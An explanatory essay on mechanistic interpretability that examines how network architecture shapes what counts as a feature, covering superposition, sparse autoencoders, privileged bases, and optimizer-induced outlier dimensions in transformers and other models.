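# How a neural network's architecture changes what counts as a feature

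## What researchers mean by a feature, and the four kinds of network

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's output by working out what these numbers represent and how each layer's numbers determine the next layer's. Their basic unit of explanation is the feature, which is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a dog in a photograph or the tense of a verb.

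Researchers have looked for features in networks that are built quite differently. Some slide a small detector along the input, some compare each word with every earlier word, and some go through the input once while updating a fixed-size memory. The architecture affects where features can occur and what form they can take, so a method that works well on one kind of network may miss many of the features in another.

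The word "feature" has no settled meaning. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call features: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). The paper treats this ambiguity as a sign of real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

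### One property in four forms

A network might represent the property "this text is French" with a neuron, meaning one entry in a layer's list of activations. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched the Pythia family of language models for neurons that tell languages apart, and found some that are active almost only on French. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, holding one such neuron at zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% and barely changed it on other text. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, the increase was 0.2%, presumably because the larger model has other ways to detect French. The neuron also responds to French names in the middle of other languages, so it isn't quite a detector of French text.

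French might instead be a direction. Researchers can average a model's activations over many French tokens (words or pieces of words) and over tokens of another language, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a vector that can represent French even if no single entry does. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling the language in which a model answers, tests such vectors on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The experimenters added the vector to the residual stream, which is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. For French, this scored 96.4 out of 100 on a measure that combines answering in the right language with answering the question. Manipulating a set of language-sensitive neurons scored 96.5. These two scores are too close to favor either description of French, although the direction did somewhat better over all 32 languages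 (84.5 against 80.1). The scores measure control over the language a model writes, and what controls that may not be how the network represents the language it has read.

In a convolutional network, the natural candidate for a feature is a filter, a small set of weights that the network applies to every run of a few consecutive words. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2018) starts from the common view that each filter detects a class of such runs. For example, a filter might give a high score to French phrases such as "il y a" or "n'est pas" wherever they occur. In the standard design, which *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) describes step by step, the network then keeps only each filter's highest score in the text, so the later layers receive these scores but not the words.

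A recurrent network, which processes one token at a time, could represent French as a change to its memory. The first few French words would alter the recurrent state (the fixed-size memory that the network carries from one token to the next), and the change would last until later tokens overwrote it. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) sets out to explain the change that a single token makes, called a write. Other researchers describe recurrent computation as a path through the space of possible states, according to the survey of methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026).

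### Three definitions, and a case where they disagree

Gurnee and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that most people would recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly defines it as any representation in the model that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. But a network may rely on something nobody has a concept for. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that if AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, found some important chemical structure that people did not yet understand, it would be odd to deny that the structure was a feature.

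A second definition identifies features with directions in activation space. If feature $i$ is present to degree $f_i$ and has direction $w_i$, the activation vector is

$$h = \sum_i f_i w_i .$$

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each feature as a direction in its activation space. A practical argument for this is that the next layer can pick out a feature stored this way with a single weighted sum. But a space contains far more directions than anyone would call features. Elhage and colleagues observe that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of them, even though all three have directions.

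Under the remaining definition, a feature is a unit that the network's own computation uses. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe the statistics of a set of vectors, from features of the model, which the later computation uses. Some researchers have responded by decomposing the weights instead of the activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents one such method, which explains a network in terms of the parameters it uses on each input and should apply to any architecture.

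A small experiment shows that something can meet some of these definitions but not others. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict strings of balanced brackets. The depth at each position is the number of brackets still open, so in `({})` it runs 1, 2, 1, 0. Depth looks like a feature by the first two definitions, because it is easy to understand and a linear probe (a simple predictor trained on the activations) could read it off, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Yet when they erased the directions the probe had found, accuracy on those harder versions did not fall. Accuracy depended instead on the attention link from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match. Blocking that link cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points,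 compared with 1.4 points for a randomly chosen link.

The network does not ignore depth entirely, since further interventions showed that the decoded directions play some part in computing where attention goes. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on retrieving one token, which may favour this outcome. But *Causality is Key* recounts a similar pattern beyond brackets, in an older language model called BERT. Probes read parts of speech from BERT with over 97% accuracy, but removing the information they relied on had little effect on its predictions.

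A feature, in the strict sense most useful for comparing architectures, is a property of the input that a network both represents and uses. It doesn't need to have a name or lie along a single direction.

### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and interference

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If every neuron were monosemantic, responding to one thing, researchers could find features mostly by labelling neurons.

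The leading explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, make the idea precise with two conditions. The feature directions must overlap, in that each has a nonzero dot product with at least one other, and a single readout must recover every feature to within a stated error. Overlap has a cost. For directions of length one, reading feature $i$ by taking the dot product with its direction gives

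$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j ,$$

and the sum on the right is interference, the error in reading one feature that comes from others with overlapping directions.

Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. If two features lie on two separate neurons and the arrangement is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still at right angles and do not interfere. Bricken and colleagues give a different kind of counterexample, in which a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the lowest achievable loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

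The smallest picture of superposition in a plane has three features in two dimensions. Place three directions of length one at 120 degrees to each other:

$$w_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

The dot product of any two directions is $-\tfrac12$. We assume each feature's value is zero or more, and read it by taking the dot product with its direction and replacing any negative result with zero. The ReLU function, which is standard in neural networks, makes this replacement.

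If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, then $h = t\,w_1$ and the three dot products are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. ReLU sets the two negative numbers to zero, so the output is $t$, 0, 0, which matches the input exactly whatever the size of $t$. The same holds for the other two features by symmetry.

With two features active at equal strength $t$, the readout gives $t/2$, $t/2$ and 0, so the right features appear at half their strength. If one is at least twice as strong as the other, the readout for the weaker one is 0. If all three are equally active, the vectors cancel and $h = 0$. An input with no active features gives the same activation, so no readout can tell the two cases apart.

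This trade-off is worthwhile only when features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is active independently on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on about 0.03% of them. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks trained on rare features arrange them in triangles and similar shapes. How much this depends on the architecture is a separate question.

Shi and colleagues show how much the ReLU matters in an even tighter case, with two features at opposite ends of a single line. As the features become rare, a ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly, while the best purely linear readout never explains more than half of the variance of either. A poor score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

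### The sparse autoencoder, and why a latent is only evidence

Since superposition hides features from anyone who inspects neurons one at a time, researchers have turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use the following form. The encoder gives each unit of the SAE, known as a latent, an activity that depends on the activation vector $x$:

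$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_i \cdot x + b_i\right).$$

The decoder rebuilds $x$ by adding up one learned vector per latent, its atom $d_i$, in proportion to that activity:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts the encoder vectors $e_i$, the atoms and the constants $b_i$ and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ to minimise the average over many activations of

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert .$$

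The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the factor $\lVert d_i \rVert$, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activities and lengthening the atoms, with no change in the reconstruction.

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance. One latent responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Changing a latent's activity often changed the model's output in the way its label suggested.

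The report calls these units features, which goes beyond the evidence. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous test of whether the units capture the model's computations. The loss above has no term for what later layers do with $x$. It rewards a compact description of the activations, which could in principle divide them up in ways the network doesn't use. Because training ignores downstream effects, Bricken and colleagues treat those effects as an independent check.

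Three results give more specific reasons for caution. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Young found that fewer than 1% of atoms had a close match between SAEs trained on a recurrent layer's memory from different random starting points, though the numbers of atoms of each broad type were fairly stable. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows that a latent's resemblance to a known direction is a poor guide to whether the model uses it. Removing latents chosen with regard to how they activate changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as removing those closest in direction to a probe for true and false statements.

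A latent is a hypothesis about a feature. Shi and colleagues propose a scale for the strength of the evidence behind such a hypothesis, running from showing that some readout can predict the property to giving an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. A reconstruction score alone falls well short of the top of this scale, while an intervention that changes behaviour through the claimed pathway comes much closer.

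### Four ways of connecting positions

Every architecture has an inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others built into a network or its training before it sees data. A large part of that bias comes from how the network connects positions in the input and what it reuses from one position to the next. In the equations below, $x_t$ is the vector at position $t$.

A convolution applies a filter of width $k$ to a window of neighbouring positions:

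$$y_t = \sigma\left(\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} W_j\, x_{t+j} + b\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU. It shares the weights $W_j$ across all positions, so the same detector operates at the beginning of a text and at the end.

Attention, the characteristic operation of the transformer, takes a weighted average over earlier positions:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{ts}\, V x_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\left(\frac{(Q x_t)\cdot(K x_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

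Here softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and $d$ is the number of entries in each of the vectors $Qx_t$ and $Kx_s$. Attention uses the same matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ at every position but computes a separate weight $a_{ts}$ for each pair of positions in each input. One set of these matrices makes up an attention head. A transformer layer has several heads, which add their results to the residual stream, and an MLP, which processes each position separately with the same weights.

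A simple recurrent network passes everything through its state $h_t$:

$$h_t = \tanh\left(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b\right).$$

A recurrent network applies the same update rule at every time step. Information from an earlier step reaches a later one only if every update in between preserves it.

A state-space layer also carries a state, but the update is linear in that state:

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t .$$

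A state-space layer uses the same matrices at every position or, in newer "selective" models such as Mamba, the same rule for computing them from the current token. When the matrices are constant, repeated substitution from an empty state gives $h_t = \sum_{s \le t} A^{t-s} B\, x_s$, a convolution whose filter reaches back to the first token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) describes how early models of this family used this equivalence to run as a convolution in training and as a recurrence when generating text. It also points out that state-space layers are harder to interpret in one respect, because they lack the explicit weights between pairs of positions that researchers can inspect in attention.

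The categories overlap. Some recent recurrent layers keep a matrix as their state instead of a vector, and hybrid models mix recurrent or state-space layers with ordinary attention.

### Four questions for any claim about a feature

Given this variety, "the network has a feature for French" is incomplete as it stands. A full claim has to answer four questions.

1. Where does the researcher read the activations? The place, or site, may be a neuron layer, the residual stream or a recurrent state, and the answer can change the finding. A model that completes "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with" has to get from the Space Needle to Washington on the way. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) reports that in Mamba-2 a readout of the recurrent state recovered intermediate concepts of this sort better than a readout of the residual stream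 on every family of tests.

2. Do the axes mean anything? A neuron is a sensible candidate only if something in the architecture or the training sets the coordinate axes apart from other directions. Where nothing does, one could rotate all the activations, undo the rotation in the next layer's weights, and have a network with identical behaviour and entirely different "neurons".

3. What shape does one feature have? A single direction is the usual assumption, but Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Interventions on Mistral 7B and on a Llama model indicated that both compute with such circles when working out, for instance, which day falls a given number of days after another. They count a feature as irreducibly multi-dimensional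 when no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or that never occur together. The circle comes close to meeting that test, so cutting it into separate directions would misdescribe the unit the model works with.

4. Which copies count as the same feature? A convolutional filter that responds to "il y a" at the fifth word and again at the fiftieth produces two activations from one set of weights, and it seems natural to count one feature. The case is less clear for a recurrent state, where the trace of a French word may point in one direction just after the network has read it and in another twenty tokens later.

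## Privileged bases: when a single neuron is a meaningful unit

A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training treats differently from other directions. Without one, there is little point in studying a network neuron by neuron.

### Which changes of coordinates a layer can absorb

In some networks the axes are arbitrary. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, give the example of two layers of weights with nothing between them, which compute $f(x) = W_2 W_1 x$. For any rotation $O$,

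$$W_2 W_1 x = (W_2 O^{-1})(O W_1)\,x .$$

The weights $OW_1$ and $W_2O^{-1}$ therefore give the same function, with neurons that are mixtures of the original ones.

A coordinate-wise function between the layers, such as ReLU, removes this freedom. For example, if $h = (1, -1)$ and the rotation is 45 degrees anticlockwise, applying ReLU first gives $(1, 0)$, which rotates to $(0.71, 0.71)$. Rotating first gives $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU does not change.

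The next layer could repair this one vector by shrinking $(1.41, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, but it can't repair every vector. For example, ReLU normally turns $(-2, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. The rotation sends $(-2, 1)$ to $(-2.12, -0.71)$, which ReLU turns into $(0, 0)$, the same output it gives for a vector of zeros. The rotated network therefore can't distinguish these two inputs after ReLU, although the original network could.

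In general, a layer with the coordinate-wise function $\sigma$ can absorb an invertible change of coordinates $A$ if there is an invertible matrix $B$ with

$$\sigma(Ax) = B\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x,$$

because the next layer's weights can then include $B^{-1}$. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, call the set of all such $A$ the intertwiner group of $\sigma$. For ReLU, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains, the group consists of the matrices $PD$, where $D$ multiplies each coordinate by a positive number and $P$ reorders the coordinates. For example, doubling the first coordinate of $(1, -1)$ and swapping the two gives $(-1, 2)$. ReLU turns this into $(0, 2)$, and the next layer can swap and halve to recover $(1, 0)$. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that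 GELU and sigmoid, two other common activation functions, likewise allow nothing beyond reordering and rescaling.

Reordering and rescaling neurons map each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis, but a 45-degree rotation does not. This is exactly how ReLU privileges the coordinate axes. When comparing networks, a neuron's position in the list and the absolute size of a ReLU neuron's activation are meaningless, because another network could compute the same function with its neurons in a different order or with that neuron ten times as active.

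### Three claims about the axes

Researchers who say that neurons are meaningful may have any of three claims in mind.

- The design of the network singles out the axes. For a layer with ReLU this follows from the algebra above.
- Independently trained networks agree on the axes, so that a neuron in one has a close counterpart in another.
- The axes match properties that people can interpret.

The claim about agreement needs no outside notion of meaning (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*), while the claim about interpretable properties needs something external to compare the neurons with. None of the three claims guarantees another. A ReLU network with random weights has a privileged basis before it has learned anything. Two trained networks could share neurons that nobody can interpret, and one network might have a single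 neuron for French while another spreads French over fifty neurons. A privileged axis can also be polysemantic, since it only has to be special in some respect.

### Rotation tests on convolutional networks

The first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 64 filters, many of which visibly detect edges. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, randomly rotated this set, so that each new filter was a mixture of all the old ones. The edge detectors nearly disappeared. Several popular measures of similarity between networks ignore rotations by design, so they treat the two sets of filters as equivalent.

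Deeper filters are hard to judge by eye, so Khosla and Williams used a score that depends on the axes. They showed two networks the same images, recorded each neuron's responses, and paired the neurons so as to make the average correlation as high as possible. For networks with $N$ neurons each, the score is

$$s(X, Y) = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{corr}\left(x_i,\, y_{\pi(i)}\right),$$

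where $x_i$ and $y_j$ are lists of responses and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A more general version handles networks of different sizes. They then rotated one network's activations by larger and larger amounts and recomputed the score. If both networks have the same two uncorrelated, equally variable neurons, for instance, the score starts at 1 and falls to 0.71 after a rotation of 45 degrees. If networks shared only the overall geometry of their activations, rotation would make no systematic difference.

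The score fell steadily with rotation in both early and late layers. This held for networks that differed only in their random starting weights, for two convolutional architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different image datasets. This is evidence of agreement between networks, but it is little evidence of interpretability. Khosla and Williams remark that most hidden units have no identifiable meaning.

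Brown and colleagues first tested whether a network depends on its axes. They took a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard small-image dataset, and applied a random rotation to one layer just before its activation function. They froze that layer, retrained all the later ones, and repeated the procedure layer by layer. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as when they replaced the same layers with untrained random weights, although the first few layers were more tolerant. So the later layers cannot simply adapt to an arbitrary basis.

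Their results were more negative, though, on whether independently trained networks agree on a basis. They paired neurons across such networks and made the networks up to 32 times as wide. If wide networks converged on one basis, the correlation between paired neurons would approach 1 as width grew, but it hardly changed. Except among the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched each other better than two trained ones did.

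The conflict with Khosla and Williams arises mostly because the two groups used different comparisons. Khosla and Williams found that neurons match better between networks than rotated axes do. Brown and colleagues found that the match is neither nearly perfect nor better than before training. Both results are consistent with networks agreeing on their neurons to a limited degree. Because untrained networks can also get a high matching score, such a score alone can't show that two networks have learned the same features, so the change under rotation is more informative.

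What a network learns may depend heavily on its early layers. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks the same frozen first two blocks and trained the rest from different starting points, the networks' later neurons matched much better than they did without the shared blocks. This held for a modern convolutional network and for a vision transformer.

### Changing only the activation function

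Khosla and Williams suggest that the activation function leads networks to favour some bases over others. Comparing trained networks can't establish this, because they differ in too many ways. A better experiment changes only the symmetry of the activation function.

In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce an image after passing it through a narrow layer. Instead of applying tanh to each neuron, Bird applied it along other chosen directions, in one case 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons. Bird kept the rest of the setup as neutral about direction as possible, including by training with plain gradient descent with momentum. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions and showed no preference for the ordinary neuron axes. This suggests that neurons seem special in ordinary networks because designers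 apply the activation function to them.

The companion paper, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, goes further and removes the special directions altogether. An isotropic activation function treats every direction alike, changing a vector's length but leaving its direction as it was. The isotropic version of tanh is

$$f(x) = \tanh(\lVert x \rVert)\, \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert},$$

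which agrees with ordinary tanh along each axis and differs elsewhere. The vector $(1, -1)$ from before shows the difference. Ordinary tanh gives $(0.76, -0.76)$, and rotating the result by 45 degrees gives $(1.08, 0)$, whereas rotating first and then applying tanh gives $(0.89, 0)$. With the isotropic version, both orders give $(0.89, 0)$.

Bird trained five autoencoders of each kind on CIFAR images and examined a layer of 18 neurons. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams along the axes or along diagonals between them. The number of activations close to a plane through two axes rose from about 2,000 early in training to around 200,000. With isotropic tanh, the number stayed near 2,000 and the activations spread out more smoothly. The layer came before any activation function, so later layers must have influenced it through training, and the beams did not come directly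 from tanh squashing its inputs. Leaky ReLU is a very different function, but its ordinary and isotropic versions showed a similar contrast.

In a deeper isotropic network, the activations formed some clusters, but mostly away from the axes, as one would expect if the clusters came from the data. These are small networks that reconstruct images, and Bird judged the patterns largely from density plots. The experiments show that an activation function can make activations align with the axes, but how strong the effect is in a large language model is still unknown.

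A network built with isotropic functions has no privileged basis in its hidden layers, so analysing its individual neurons would be pointless. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, uses the freedom to choose a basis by rotating the layers on either side of a weight matrix. This can turn the matrix into a set of one-to-one connections without changing the function the network computes.

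### The residual stream and the Adam optimizer

A transformer contains both kinds of space. The hidden neurons of an MLP pass through a coordinate-wise function, so their axes are privileged, as are those of a ReLU recurrent network, whose state never leaves the quadrant of non-negative values. The residual stream is different, and the coordinates inside an attention head have a similar freedom. Every component reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ and adds its result through another matrix $W_{\text{out}}$. If we rotate the stream by $R$, we can replace every $W_{\text{out}}$ with $R W_{\text{out}}$ and every $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}} R^{-1}$. Each component then receives

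$$(W_{\text{in}} R^{-1})(R x) = W_{\text{in}}\, x,$$

just as before. Normalisation layers complicate this slightly, but a layer that only divides the vector by its length has no effect on the argument, because rotation preserves length.

In trained transformers, residual-stream coordinates are more special than random directions, although in theory they shouldn't be. The most visible sign is a handful of outlier dimensions, coordinates with values far larger than the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this mismatch in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. They ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attributed it to the optimizer, Adam. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) followed up on this hypothesis in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* and agreed.

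Adam's path depends on the choice of axes, even when the loss does not, because Adam adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step, the result is roughly the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose two parameters have the gradient $(3, 1)$. Plain gradient descent takes a step in proportion to $(3, 1)$, while Adam takes one in proportion to $(1, 1)$. If the same problem is written in coordinates rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(1.41, 2.83)$. Adam again steps in proportion to $(1, 1)$, but in the original coordinates that step is $(1.41, 0)$. Gradient descent would have taken the same step in either case.

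*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) works out this difference for a simple model that factors a matrix into two parts. Gradient descent (with or without momentum) and the newer optimizers Muon and Shampoo respect the model's rotational symmetry, but Adam and RMSProp, which both adjust steps coordinate by coordinate, do not. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) found that this dependence has practical effects in transformers, which Adam trains less well after a random rotation of the parameter space.

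None of this explains why features would move towards the axes. Caples wrote in a comment that gradient descent neither favors nor disfavors aligned features, and that a random starting point is very unlikely to be aligned. Adam makes the axes different from other directions, and the features "somehow" align with them, according to Caples. Caples guessed that a model trained first with Adam and then with gradient descent would keep its privileged basis.

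Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test in *From Attention to Activation*, where they built a version of Adam without the preference for the axes. Their OrthoAdam multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation, applies Adam's calculation, and rotates the resulting step back. They measured outliers with kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and grows when a few values are extreme. A vector of $D$ coordinates with one entry far larger than the rest has a kurtosis of about $D$, and rotating the vector to spread that entry across the coordinates lowers the kurtosis to about 3.

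The experiments involved training GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters. Some runs used a modified softmax that lets an attention head give little weight to every token. Some also replaced the usual normalisation, which has a separate learned scale for each coordinate, with one that has a single learned scale.

| Optimizer | Scales in normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis | Perplexity (lower is better) |
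|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one shared | modified | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | one shared | modified | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | one shared | modified | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent | one shared | modified | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | modified | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | one shared | standard | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate (RMSNorm) | modified | 380.9 | 26.7 |
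| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate (LayerNorm) | modified | 188.4 | 26.6 |

The runs with gradient descent lasted eight times as long as the others, so their perplexities are not comparable with the rest. The first and fifth rows are evidence that Adam helps cause the outliers, since rotating its internal state removed them and barely hurt performance. Adam is not the only cause, because the last three rows show that the outliers came back even under OrthoAdam when the model used either the standard softmax or a separate scale for each coordinate.

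In longer runs, Kaul and colleagues measured kurtosis separately for the first token and for later tokens. With the standard softmax, switching a GPT-2-style model to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but the first token's was still 446. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone barely changed the kurtosis of later tokens (170.0 before, 169.5 after), which fell to 6.9 only when OrthoAdam was combined with the modified softmax. These results are compatible with the Anthropic finding about normalisation. Outliers can survive a change to the normalisation when the model is trained with Adam, and a separate scale for each coordinate can still produce them when Adam's preference for the axes is gone.

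Longer training may make the problem worse. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) compared three vision models and found that outliers in the feed-forward layers were larger in SigLIP than in CLIP, and larger still in SigLIP2. They attributed the trend to prolonged training with AdamW, a variant of Adam. But the models also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training length.

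Outlier dimensions are poor candidates for features, though they are the clearest sign of a privileged basis in the residual stream. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input, and suspect that these coordinates don't correspond to anything meaningful in the text. A coordinate that is always large can't by itself distinguish one input from another.

### Twelve language models on their own axes

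In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues addressed a separate question, whether ordinary residual-stream coordinates carry meaning. They studied 12 language models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of Llama-3.2, and one model each from Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. Mamba is a state-space model, not a transformer.

The main comparison used 627 English sentences. For each coordinate of one model, the experimenters used some of the sentences to find the best-correlated coordinate of a second model, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating the second model's coordinates. They left out the first token of each sentence, where extreme activations had inflated the results. Pythia-160M was the reference model, and they matched coordinates in both directions for every pair.

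The mean correlation was 0.27 on the models' native axes and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) is small, but it was positive for all 12 pairs. A second Pythia model, trained from a different random start, matched the reference better overall, at 0.30, but its correlation fell by about as much under rotation as the others' did. Random axes score well above zero partly because the procedure picks the best of hundreds or thousands of them, and at least one will usually correlate somewhat with any given target.

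de Varda and colleagues ran the same test with other targets. One was brain activity, recorded by fMRI in language regions while people read the sentences. The rest were linguistic properties, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant people find a word.

| Target | Native axes minus random axes | Models with a positive difference |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.021 | 12 of 12 |
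| Brain activity, first experiment | 0.011 | 12 of 12 |
| Brain activity, second experiment | 0.019 | 12 of 12 |
| Inflection of invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammaticality | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Category membership ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

De Varda and colleagues also used gradient descent to find the rotation whose axes most closely matched each target. These axes matched better than the native ones for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin, although the margin was smaller for the brain data. One shared set of axes, fitted to all the linguistic properties together, did as well as separate sets, so the advantage didn't come from giving each property its own rotation. The researchers therefore call the native axes "partially canonical",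 meaning better than random but far from the best available.

Two further results help explain the gap. When they trained a linear readout for a linguistic property, its weights were concentrated on fewer coordinates in the native basis than after random rotations, in every model. They also followed Pythia models of five sizes through training. The advantage of the native axes started at 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero, and grew to about 0.014, mostly late in training, so training creates nearly all of it. They suggest Adam as one possible source. A related possibility is that a residual coordinate which receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons takes on their response patterns.

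Mamba showed much the same pattern as the transformers, so the pattern doesn't require self-attention. Adam and its variants are standard for training language models, and a shared optimizer would be enough to explain the similarity. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with Adam and OrthoAdam would help settle this, but the experiment doesn't include such a pair.

### Whether so small a gap justifies studying neurons

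The argument for studying residual-stream neurons is that the result is consistent. If the axes were arbitrary, the native basis would lose to a random rotation about half the time, but it never lost in the 12 comparisons between models. Methods whose results don't change under rotation, including many standard ways of comparing networks, will miss whatever this difference reflects.

The effect is consistent, but an analyst also needs it to be large. A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a target coordinate, and 0.25 for about 6%. On average, the best residual-stream neuron for a property is only slightly more informative than the best of an equal number of random directions. The optimal rotation does much better than either, which suggests that most of the relevant structure lies along other directions and favours methods that look for directions. The average gap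 of 0.021 could come from a slight alignment of every coordinate or a strong alignment of a few, and the concentrated readouts hint that some coordinates matter much more than others.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) suggests that networks can agree only loosely on which directions hold which concepts. Oskin trained 12-layer transformers the size of the smallest GPT-2 and compared their middle layers. After two models with different random starts were aligned by the directions they use to predict tokens, their concepts still lay in sets of directions about 90 degrees apart, as unrelated sets would be. Oskin also chose a random basis before training and added a term to the loss that pushed the middle layers to organise themselves around it. The models adopted this basis and performed just as well, so the task does not require the basis it replaced. The slight average tendency across coordinates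 that De Varda and colleagues measured could exist alongside this freedom.

The case is stronger for MLP neurons and doesn't depend on the gap of 0.021, because the coordinate-wise function guarantees that their axes are privileged. De Varda and colleagues cite recent work in which circuits traced through MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits built from sparse autoencoder latents. The case is also stronger for convolutional networks, whose native axes came much closer to the best rotation in earlier tests of the same kind than those of language models do. De Varda and colleagues speculate that this is because language forces a network to reuse the same coordinates for many purposes. Part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since convolutional layers usually apply ReLU to their activations and the residual stream has no coordinate-wise function.

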